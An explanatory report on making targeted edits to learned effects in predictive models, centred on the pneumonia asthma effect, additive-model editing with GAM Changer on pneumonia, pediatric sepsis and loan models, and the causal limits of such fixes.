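# Correcting What a Model Has Learned: Targeted Changes to Predictions in Simple Models and Large Neural Networks

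## How models learn unwanted effects and where they can be changed

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a model trained on hospital records can learn that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. This happens because the hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. The pattern is true of the records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat at home would endanger some of its most vulnerable patients.

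An unwanted effect is a pattern in the training data that should not drive the decision the model is used for. Such patterns appear in lending, hiring, and other areas where organisations train models on their own past decisions. A targeted change, or edit, deliberately alters one learned effect while trying to leave the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. People often claim that such edits are easy in simple models and hopeless in large neural networks. Testing that claim requires knowing where unwanted effects come from, what the inside of each kind of model looks like, and what counts as a successful edit.

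### Predicting the past and acting on it

A predictive model is trained on a table of past cases, such as patients, loans or job applicants, with one case per row. Most columns hold inputs such as age or income, and one holds the target (also called the label), which is the recorded outcome the model has to predict, such as death or default on a loan. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the formula's predictions come close to the recorded outcomes, and developers then test the model on cases they held back from training. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

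This procedure gives weight to any input that helps predict the target, whatever the reason. It therefore does not distinguish causes from by-products of what doctors or lenders did at the time.

A heart-disease model from New Zealand has this problem. It was developed from the records of more than 400,000 patients, and one of its inputs was whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) used the model to calculate the five-year risk for a woman who smokes and takes these drugs. The result was 11%, which fell to 8% when they switched the medication input to "no". She should not stop taking the drugs because of this. The difference probably arises because people on these drugs have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model did not include. Both figures may describe the patients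 in the records well enough, but they can't be used to predict what would happen to this woman if she stopped.

A model can remain accurate after it goes into use and still cause harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical clinic that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It keeps the therapy for those with the longest expected survival, which it predicts from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner, so they lose the therapy, but their tumours also respond better to radiation. The clinic now treats the wrong people, the gap in survival widens, and the model's ranking of patients looks as good as before or better. The researchers also prove that this case belongs to a class of such models.

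### Three sources of unwanted effects

In the asthma case, the unwanted effect comes from past treatment. The records contain outcomes under the care that people received, so a low recorded risk may result from that care. Van Geloven and colleagues find the same weakness in QRISK3, a score that British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during the follow-up period, so a person may appear to be at low risk because similar people later started taking them.

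Retraining a model on new data may not correct it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with lung failure a 9% chance. He and others like him go without ECMO and die, so when the developers retrain the model on the new records, its prediction drops to 0%.

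A second source of unwanted effects is a target that measures the wrong thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome that decision-makers care about from the recorded stand-in that a model can predict. For example, a supervisor's reviews may stand in for job performance, re-arrest for reoffending, and the cost of care for medical need. The last substitution did serious harm in American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) showed that a widely used algorithm predicted costs and, because health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients, understated how ill the Black patients were. To find such problems, Guerdan and colleagues recommend imagining that the model predicts the recorded target perfectly and asking what would still be worrying. Any problem that remains is usually a fault of the target, and improving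 the model's accuracy will not remove it.

The third source is proxies, inputs that carry information about another input. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans. The data have no column for skin colour, but they include postcodes, which often correlate with ethnicity. Removing a protected trait from the data can therefore leave information about it in other inputs. That information may be confined to a small part of an input's range. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, imagines a yes-or-no variable that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for only some of its members. Its overall correlation with the group may be weak, even though every "yes" identifies a member.

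Proxies do most harm in combination with bad targets. A model can penalise a group only as far as its inputs allow it to recognise the group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured this by changing some of a disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable, training models that never saw the protected trait, and testing them on unaltered records. In a standard dataset on incomes, the other inputs predicted a person's gender with an AUC of 0.93. The model trained on the original data correctly recognised high earners 8 percentage points more often among men than among women. Changing a fifth of the high-earning women's labels widened the gap to 21 points, and changing all of them widened it to 55. In a dataset on reoffending, where the inputs predicted race with an AUC of only 0.69, changing labels in the same way produced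 no statistically significant change.

### From weighted sums to language models

The simplest model in common use is a weighted sum. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The sum can be any number and is a score in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the outcome. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and a score of 0, and a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9 and a score of about −2.197. The formula 1/(1+e^(−s)) converts a score s back to a probability.

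The same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting score. Adding 1 to a score of −2.197 raises the risk from 10% to about 23%, while adding 1 to a score of 0 raises it from 50% to about 73%. So the same edit can change one person's predicted risk a lot and another's only a little. A weighted sum is otherwise easy to interpret, because each weight is the change in log-odds for one unit of its input and is the same for everyone.

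That last property is often unrealistic. Risk may be flat until the age of 50 and climb steeply afterwards. An additive model (a generalized additive model, or GAM) allows for this by replacing each weight with a curve:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + … 

Each f is a term that gives one input's contribution to the score, and some versions add terms for pairs of inputs. A person can view each single-input term as a graph and each pair term as a heat map. A single weight is typically the height of a curve over a short stretch, such as ages 81 to 83, and changing it moves only the scores of people in that stretch. Because the terms are added together, an editor can change one curve without altering the others, as Wang, Kale and colleagues point out in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022).

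Readable models lose little accuracy on tabular data. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better, although neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more inputs. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) introduced an additive model with pairs of inputs that ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods across 300 tabular datasets. These results don't carry over to images or text, because a single pixel or letter means nothing by itself and its effect can't be drawn as a sensible curve.

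Boosted trees lie further along the scale. A decision tree sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is below a certain level or the loan is longer than five years, and gives each resulting group a number. Training adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and the prediction comes from all of them together. A single tree is easy to read, but *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) notes that the interaction of a large number of trees limits how far a person can follow the whole model. A weight in this model is the number at the end of a branch. Changing it shifts the prediction for every case that reaches that branch, but rarely removes an effect, because dozens of other trees may use the same input.

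A neural network passes its inputs through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Each weight is used in nearly every case, and its effect on the output depends on all the other weights. Single neurons in the middle of the network usually respond to several unrelated concepts, and this overlap makes the results of an intervention hard to predict, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). Researchers can recover part of the structure with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as features a person can often name.

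Language models are neural networks with billions of weights that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. An editor can inspect every weight, but the weights aren't labeled by function or importance, and a weight's position reveals little about either. For example, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that multiplying one particular weight by four in LLaMA2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, reduced the output to nonsense strings. Disturbing a randomly chosen weight of the same type made no significant difference.

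### Places to make a change

An editor has six places to intervene, and each suits some situations better than others:

- The data or the target: a health system retrains its model to predict illness instead of cost.
- The inputs: a lender trims the length of an applicant's credit history, so that very long histories no longer reveal age. The example is Sharma's.
- A term or weight: a doctor flattens a dip in one curve of an additive model.
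- The activations: while a network reads a résumé, an engineer removes the component that lies along a direction associated with gender.
- The output: a bank adjusts the finished scores, or moves the cut-off for approving a loan.
- The written instructions to a language model: an employer tells the model to disregard the applicant's name.

Some changes require access that the editor may not have. A company that rents a language model over the internet can usually rewrite the model's instructions, prepare the inputs and adjust the answers, but it cannot change the weights or activations. Curves can be edited only in models that have them.

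The right correction also depends on the source of the effect. If the target is wrong, the whole model predicts the wrong quantity, and changing one term will not fix that. If past treatment produced the effect, retraining on the same records will reproduce it, so someone has to supply the missing knowledge from another source, such as a clinical trial or a doctor's judgement. If the effect comes from a proxy, removing that input and retraining may lead the model to rely on correlated inputs instead.

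### Judging an edit

Researchers who edit language models test for efficacy, generalization and locality, and these tests apply just as well to a risk score. Efficacy means that the edit works on the intended case. Generalization means that it also works on related cases, such as the same question in different words. Locality means that unrelated cases stay the same. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) calls efficacy "reliability" and measures locality as the share of answers to unrelated prompts that the edit leaves unchanged. For an edit that should stop a hiring model from reacting to names, efficacy is whether it works for the names used to make the edit, generalization is whether it works for other names, and locality is whether the model still ranks an experienced welder above a beginner.

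An edit that does better on one test can do worse on another. In experiments on the language model Qwen3-8B, *ALOE* (2026) found that when ROME, an older method of rewriting weights, carried its edits over to rephrased questions, its locality was 0.20 or less, where 1 would mean that no unrelated answers changed. Even a high locality score deserves some suspicion, because *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) argues that the common tests are often too insensitive to detect side effects and can make a damaging method look harmless. Someone editing an additive model doesn't face this uncertainty, since simple arithmetic gives the exact change in every person's score. Generalization is less certain there, because a correlated input may have its own curve with the same unwanted effect.

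For models whose workings nobody can read, much of the evidence comes from paired tests. The tester gives the model two inputs that differ in only one attribute, such as the same résumé under two names, and compares the answers. A consistent difference shows that the attribute affects the model's answers. Finding no difference shows less, because the test holds everything else fixed, including the college or postcode from which the model might still recognise the applicant's group.

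All of these tests concern an effect that somebody has already noticed. A fourth question is whether anyone can see what else needs fixing. This question was decisive in the pneumonia case. Caruana and colleagues write that the researchers knew several ways to repair their neural network but could not tell "what other problems might also need fixing". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the general difficulty the interpretability gap, the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. A doctor can look through the curves of an additive model and find an effect they didn't expect. With a large network, somebody generally has to suspect an effect before designing a test for it.

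## Pneumonia risk and the asthma effect

In 1987 pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States, at a cost of over $3 billion. In the mid-1990s the Cost-Effective HealthCare project, a group of doctors and computer scientists, set out to identify patients who could safely recover at home, where they would be more comfortable and their care would cost far less. The group found the asthma effect during this work. Researchers were still using the same patient records to study model editing almost thirty years later.

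### Eight models and a small difference in accuracy

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compares eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia. Each record had 46 inputs, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

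A doctor who relies on such a model to send people home needs to know how many of the supposedly safe patients die. The researchers took the patients each model ranked as most likely to survive, from the top 10% up to the top 60%, and counted the deaths. At every level, the share who died differed by no more than one percentage point across the eight models. With every model, fewer than 1.5% died among the roughly 30% of patients ranked safest.

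The neural network's best-known advantage over logistic regression comes from a different dataset, where Caruana and colleagues report that it had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of true cases a model catches against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for flagging a case changes.

These figures match results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a study of 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax. Some of the patients had stayed at home, and the outcome included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. The best-performing model averaged the predictions of ten networks with 15,104 weights each. During training, the networks also predicted related quantities, such as the length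 and cost of the hospital stay, which helped them learn how ill a patient was.

A readable model could have performed closer to the network than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but 0.774 when trained on all 1,601, possibly because of how the procedure selected its inputs. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's 0.863. On the larger dataset of 14,199 patients, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

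### The rule about asthma

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program that learned such rules. One rule predicted low risk for anyone younger than 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. Wrongly classing a patient as low-risk is worse than a false alarm, so the researchers gave it a larger penalty. When the penalty was 30 times as large, the rules classed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk. Of these, 15 died, or about 1%, which was the rate the project's doctors were aiming for.

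On one of the pneumonia datasets, the program learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers took this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that asthmatics get intensive care and probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The doctors were interpreting the pattern and had not measured how much intensive care had helped.

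The neural network had learned from the same kind of records, so the researchers assumed that it had picked up the same effect. Caruana and colleagues list three repairs that were available at the time, and each has a drawback:

- Retrain the network without asthmatic patients. It then can't learn that they do well, but it has no asthmatics to learn from at all.
- Remove the asthma input. Wheezing and chronic lung disease remain in the data and still identify some of the same people.
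- Change the recorded outcome of every asthmatic to death. The network then treats asthma as dangerous, but the new labels confuse intensive treatment with dying.

The project could have accepted one of these, but it rejected the network because there might be other hidden effects. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially intensive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The rules could not be relied on to reveal every such effect. Caruana believes that the network had also learned misleading effects of chest pain and heart disease, which the rule program never reported.

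The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

### The additive model of 2015

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients and used the same division into training and test cases. Their additive model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs, which the training procedure selected from 1,035 possible pairs. They compared it with several other models:

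| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.8460 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.8576 |

The differences are small, and a different sample of patients might change the ranking. But they provide no evidence that making the models readable reduced their accuracy.

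The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as the rule had done. By looking through the graphs, Caruana and colleagues found that the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. They suspected that, as with asthma, the cause was earlier and more intensive care, and proposed to edit or remove these terms if further investigation confirmed this.

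However, a graph doesn't show why a curve has its shape. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no values in that range. The database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. Someone who edited this curve without checking the data would be correcting an artefact of how the hospitals' records were coded.

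Whether a term needs correcting also depends on who uses the model. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under usual care should keep the asthma term unchanged, because it makes the forecast more accurate. The term becomes unwanted when a hospital uses the forecast to decide who gets that care.

### Deleting or redrawing the term

An editor can delete the asthma term, which sets its contribution to zero for everyone, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. An invented example shows the difference. A hospital admits pneumonia patients whose predicted risk of death is at least 12%, and an 86-year-old with asthma arrives. The baseline score is −2.197, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Age adds 0.35, roughly what the 2015 model gives at 86. Asthma subtracts 0.25, and all the other terms happen to cancel out:

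−2.197 + 0.35 − 0.25 = −2.097, and 1/(1 + e^2.097) ≈ 10.9%

The hospital sends this patient home. If the editor deletes the asthma term, the score becomes −1.847 and the risk 13.6%, so the hospital admits the patient. If the editor redraws the term to +0.25, the risk becomes 16.8%. For a 45-year-old with asthma, whose age term is −0.25, the same edits do not change the decision:

| Asthma term | Patient aged 86 | Patient aged 45 |
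|---|---|---|
| As learned (−0.25) | 10.9%, home | 6.3%, home |
| Deleted (0) | 13.6%, admitted | 8.0%, home |
| Redrawn (+0.25) | 16.8%, admitted | 10.0%, home |

The younger patient would cross the threshold only if the editor raised the asthma term to about +0.46. The exact value the editor chooses can therefore decide who is admitted to the hospital, and the editor has to get it from outside the model. Deleting the term also chooses a value, zero, which treats asthma as irrelevant to the risk, although the project's doctors thought it made pneumonia more dangerous.

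Deleting a term leaves the average score over the training patients unchanged because the terms are centred. Caruana and colleagues shift each term until its average over these patients is zero, and adjust the constant to compensate. If a tenth of the patients have asthma and the asthma term is −0.25 for them, it is about +0.028 for everyone else, since 0.1 × (−0.25) + 0.9 × 0.028 is roughly zero. Deleting the term raises the scores of asthmatics by 0.25 and lowers all other scores by 0.028, which cancel out on average. Without centring, each deletion would change the average, and the editor would have to correct the constant every time. Redrawing a term does change the average unless the editor centres it again.

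### Where part of the effect can remain

Deleting the asthma curve is less straightforward when the model also has pair terms. If a model has a curve for asthma and a heat map for asthma and age together, it can divide one effect between them in many ways. An overall effect of −0.25 might be entirely in the curve, entirely in the heat map, or split into −1.00 in the curve and +0.75 in the heat map. The predictions are identical in all three cases, but deleting the curve removes the effect in the first, does nothing in the second, and leaves asthma with a large positive effect in the third.

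The 2015 training method limits the problem by fitting the single-input terms first, so the pairs pick up only what is left over. But Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, warns that later adjustments can move an effect from a curve into the pairs. If an editor deletes a curve and then lets software refit the pairs, the old predictions may return while the curve still looks harmless, which Caruana calls cheating. To remove the asthma effect, an editor also has to inspect every pair that includes asthma.

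Correlated inputs can also preserve part of an effect after its term is deleted. One of the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data is the number of diseases a patient has, and asthma is among the ten conditions it counts. A patient whose only other illness is asthma therefore has a count of one instead of zero, even after the asthma term is deleted. This difference is probably harmless, because the 2015 model gives the lowest risk to patients with no other diseases. The term for chronic lung disease is dangerous because it lowers predicted risk, and it still does so after the edit for asthmatics who also have that diagnosis.

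For this reason, Caruana recommends keeping a problematic input in the data during training and editing its term afterwards. If the developers remove asthma before training, other inputs can take on some of its effect. For linear models, a formula gives the amount. The model then has no asthma curve in which the developers could see the problem or correct it.

### The edits of 2022

Wang and colleagues made the kind of repair that the 2015 paper had proposed. Their additive model, fitted to the same pneumonia records, had an AUC of 0.853. One researcher changed the model's curves in GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models on screen, after discussing each change with a doctor and two other researchers on a video call.

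They began with age. Above age 100, the predicted risk suddenly fell to that of people about 30 years younger. The drop might have been noise, because the data contain very few patients that old, or people who live that long might be unusually robust. The doctors did not want to deny care to very old patients on such weak evidence, so the team raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match the risk just below that age.

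The program measured the edit's effects on a sample of 5,000 patients. The edit affected 28 of them, a disproportionate number of whom were women. Accuracy fell by 0.0004 because the model now wrongly predicted death for two patients who had survived.

This loss is small mainly because few patients are over 100, and it is little help in judging whether the edit was right. Accuracy here means agreement with what happened to patients in hospital. If some of the oldest patients survived because they received extra care, an edit that made the model safer for admission decisions would also make it less accurate on these records.

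The team also removed a jump at age 87, where the predicted probability of death rose by 4.89% within one year of age. They replaced the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line so that patients just below the jump would not miss care they needed. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues had noticed a similar jump and wondered whether doctors treated patients over 85 differently. If doctors gave these patients less intensive care, the jump would be another treatment effect, one that makes the group look more fragile than it is.

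Finally, the team deleted the asthma term, which gave asthmatics an average risk, other things being equal. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative because the risk should arguably be above average, and they say more experiments are needed to decide whether to raise it.

### The risk without hospital treatment

Further experiments are hard to avoid because the pneumonia records don't contain the missing number. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) argues that the asthma effect was not an error in the model. The model predicted patients' chances of survival with usual hospital care, while the researchers wanted to know their chances at home. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues had explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but asthmatics showed that this assumption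 could fail. Lasko and colleagues think the researchers should have questioned the assumption, and that changing the asthma weight merely patched the model.

Caruana and colleagues knew that asthmatics would fare much worse without hospital care, so the disagreement is mostly about the remedy. The criticism of the remedy is strong. Suppose, in another invented example, that hospital treatment halves the odds of death for every patient. A patient with a predicted risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would have odds of 2 to 9 at home, a risk of about 18%. A doctor could inspect all 56 terms and find nothing suspicious, because the whole effect would be in the constant. The curves can reveal a treatment effect only when some groups of patients benefited more than others, as asthmatics did.

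Predicting a different target would avoid the problem. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes the target of interest as the risk of death if all patients received care of the same quality. This target would remove the advantage that asthmatics got from special treatment. To decide whether to send a patient home, however, the model would need to predict the risk of death if all patients were cared for at home.

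According to *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023), estimating that risk requires training data in which at least some people went without the treatment. All 14,199 patients were in hospital, so neither the neural network, the additive model nor any other method can learn from these records alone what would have happened to them at home. Deleting the asthma term replaces a misleading number with a neutral one, but it does not reveal the true risk of an untreated asthmatic.

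Data on both groups would help but would not solve everything. As *Prediction under interventions* (2023) explains, once a patient has received one treatment, nobody can observe what the other would have done. A randomised trial gets around this by assigning treatment by chance, which makes the two groups comparable. Cooper and colleagues ruled out such a trial for pneumonia as unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home.

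Their later dataset did include patients treated at home, but the analysis again assumed that patients treated in hospital would have done equally well at home. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that following the neural network would have meant treating 394 of 686 test patients at home, compared with the 280 who actually stayed there. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. The researchers projected savings of about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments. But 132 of the 394 had actually been in hospital, so the calculation depends on that assumption.

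Later causal research suggests that this kind of mismatch is common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of treatment with ECMO, the lung-support machine. All 58 included only patients who had received it, yet the stated main purpose of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

A harmful condition can also look protective when a model includes its consequences as inputs. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a model of Covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults, in which smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so part of the harm from smoking was probably counted under those diseases. The developers had warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but France almost excluded smokers from its measures to protect vulnerable people.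 The asthma term could be distorted in a similar way, since wheezing and blood oxygen are also inputs, and an editor who attributes the whole effect to intensive care may be only partly right.

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers choose at the outset which treatment decision a model should support, and then predict the risk under each option. With ordinary patient records, this means adjusting for the reasons some people received a treatment and others did not. If the records omit an important reason, such as how ill a patient looked to the doctor, the estimate can still be wrong.

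Another approach is to test how using the model affects patients. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues suggested randomly assigning doctors to use the model or not, then comparing their patients' outcomes. In 2005 they cited a trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which doctors who could see a model's predictions used fewer hospital resources without any adverse effect on patients' well-being. A trial like this could test an edited model without anyone knowing each patient's untreated risk. It would need to include enough asthmatics, though, because the average result for all patients can hide harm to a small group.

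## Doctors and data scientists editing risk curves

Wang and colleagues edited the pneumonia model in 2022 with GAM Changer, a program they built so that doctors and other experts could change an additive model in a web browser without writing code. They also used it on a model for sepsis in children, and they watched seven data scientists try it on a loan model. Changing a curve takes a few clicks, but people found it much harder to agree on which curves to change and how.

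### How the program changes a curve

The models in question divide a continuous input such as age into short ranges, called bins, and give each bin its own score, so a "curve" is really a series of steps. The user selects some of the steps and drags them up or down, or picks one of these operations:

- Interpolate puts the selected scores on a straight line between the two ends.
- Align gives all selected bins the score of the leftmost bin, the rightmost bin or their average.
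- Delete sets the selected scores to zero.
- The monotonicity tool makes the scores rise (or fall) throughout the selection while changing them as little as possible.

The monotonicity tool uses a method called isotonic regression. Among all rising sequences, it finds the one with the smallest sum of squared changes, where each bin counts in proportion to the number of people in it. Suppose three neighbouring bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and contain 100, 50 and 150 patients. The third score is lower than the second, so the method merges these two bins and gives both their weighted average:

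(50 × 0.5 + 150 × 0.3) / (50 + 150) = 70/200 = 0.35

The new scores are 0.2, 0.35 and 0.35, and the weighted sum of squared changes is 50 × 0.15² + 150 × 0.05² = 1.5. Lowering only the second bin to 0.3 would have made the sum 2.0, and raising only the third to 0.5 would have made it 6.0.

Merged bins receive their average, so the average score over all patients stays the same, and the tool can't raise some patients' risk without lowering that of others. In the example, scores rise by 0.05 for 150 patients and fall by 0.15 for 50. To fill in a dip without lowering anyone's risk, an editor can instead align the second and third bins to the left, which gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5.

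After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy for everyone, for the people in the selected bins, or for one group such as women. It also compares the affected people with the rest of the data on every other input and lists the largest differences first. The pneumonia team used this list to discover that its change for the very old mainly affected women. The program saves every edit with the time and a note, to which the user can add reasons. Users can undo an edit or return to an earlier version, and they must confirm all edits before saving the model.

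These safeguards help people notice and reverse a bad edit, but someone still has to recognise it as bad. Overall accuracy hardly changes when an edit affects only a few bins of one input. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the program does not prevent users from adding a harmful bias or manipulating predictions on purpose.

### Repairing a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. A physician on the team trained a model on the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital to predict which of them should be treated for sepsis. The inputs were age, six measurements such as temperature and heart rate, and 83 keywords, such as "fever", from the notes on why each child had come. The model had an AUC of 0.865. The physician edited the model while discussing the changes with three other researchers on a video call.

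They started with temperature, the most influential input. Its curve was U-shaped, as expected, because both fever and an abnormally low temperature are signs of severe sepsis. But the risk peaked at 96°F (35.6°C), and there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. The physician removed the peak by drawing a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F.

The curve was mostly flat between 100 and 104°F, possibly because of fever-reducing drugs, but it dipped between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors wait to see how children in this range respond to the drugs, and so start sepsis treatment too late for it to be counted in the model. The dip could make these children look healthier than they were, so the physician levelled it with the align tool.

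There were more small dips between 104 and 105.5°F, and the physician removed them with the monotonicity tool. The physician feared that a child might die because the child's temperature happened to fall into a dip and the model raised no alarm, and said that removing such unpredictable behaviour was "deeply safer". However, isotonic regression also lowers the peaks next to the dips, so some children in this range probably received a slightly lower score than before.

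For breathing rate, the input was the difference from the normal rate at the child's age. The risk was lowest at about five breaths per minute below normal. The physician kept this because healthy people tend to breathe more slowly than the official normal range suggests, but changed two other parts of the curve. They flattened it at rates more than 21 below normal, where the risk fell, because nothing in physiology explained the fall. They also made it rise throughout the range from 7 to 40 above normal, because faster breathing should only increase the risk. A straight line would have done this too, but it would have erased a plateau between 8 and 28. Rates in that range are common in children with bronchiolitis or asthma, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

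Blood pressure was also measured as a difference from normal. The risk peaked at 15 below normal and then fell as the pressure dropped further. Only 19 of the 5,000 children were more than 20 below normal, and most of these readings were probably errors. The physician nevertheless raised the scores for all readings below −15 to 0.38, the score at −15. This may cause false alarms when a reading is wrong, but for sepsis the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. The physician also smoothed out some fluctuations between 60 and 80 above normal, which had no physiological explanation. The risk jumped at more than 95 above normal, again probably because of faulty readings. The physician left that part of the curve unchanged because overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it.

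So the physician corrected one probable artefact and kept another because they moved the predicted risk in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues say they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

The target is whether a child received treatment for sepsis, so the records count a child whose sepsis went unnoticed as a negative case, and none of these edits can fix that. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited model for use in a large hospital and monitor its performance there over time, which they regard as a better test than accuracy on the old records.

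### Seven data scientists and a loan model

For the user study, Wang and colleagues recruited seven data scientists through the message board of InterpretML, the software library that includes GAM Changer. All had built additive models at work, four in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. Each session lasted about an hour and began with an eight-minute tutorial. The participants then edited a model that predicted whether applicants to LendingClub, an American lender, would repay their loans, and explained their thinking aloud. They had a list of suggested edits, such as making the credit-score curve rise throughout, but could depart from it.

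On a scale from 1 to 7, the participants gave the program an average of 6.14 for being easy to use, 5.86 for being easy to understand and 7.00 for being enjoyable. Everyone gave the monotonicity and delete tools the highest rating. These ratings come from a few volunteers who already used additive models, and the study didn't test whether their edits would improve lending decisions.

All seven participants had seen implausible curves in their own work, and most already had ways of dealing with them. One trained several models with different settings and picked an accurate one with the expected trends. Another used software that automatically smoothed the curves, and had found that this made models more accurate in deployment. Two who worked in finance had to remove implausible patterns because lenders must give applicants reasons for a refusal.

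The participants disagreed most clearly about applicants with little debt. In the model, the chance of repayment rose as monthly debt payments went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level, and then fell from 8% to 40%. One suggested edit was to raise the scores at the low end. Five participants thought that the low scores there made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Yet these five did not agree on what to do:

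- Two raised the scores anyway. One of them wanted a curve that never rose with debt, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt.
- One felt uncomfortable about the edit and would have consulted finance experts first.
- One kept the trend and only smoothed out small bumps.

The participant who wanted the consistent curve argued that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, would still reflect an applicant's inexperience. This is only partly true, because training fitted the curves for these inputs together with the debt curve, and each contains only its share of the effect. If an editor removes the debt curve's share, the other curves do not change to make up for it unless someone retrains the model.

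The same participant feared that people would make arbitrary changes: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Another thought that retraining a model until it learned the expected patterns was more objective than redrawing them by hand. But someone still has to decide which patterns to expect, and retraining leaves less of a record of that decision than a list of edits with reasons does.

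### How well doctors read the curves

An expert can only edit a curve safely after reading it correctly. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether twelve doctors at a German university hospital could read such graphs. The doctors looked at eight graphs from a model that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. Four graphs showed the effect of a single input, and four showed the effect of a pair of inputs. In each group, two graphs agreed with medical knowledge and two contradicted it.

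The doctors judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the graphs correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so if they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew the answer about two thirds of the time. The typical doctor still felt "certain" of understanding the graphs, and Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate their ability to read them.

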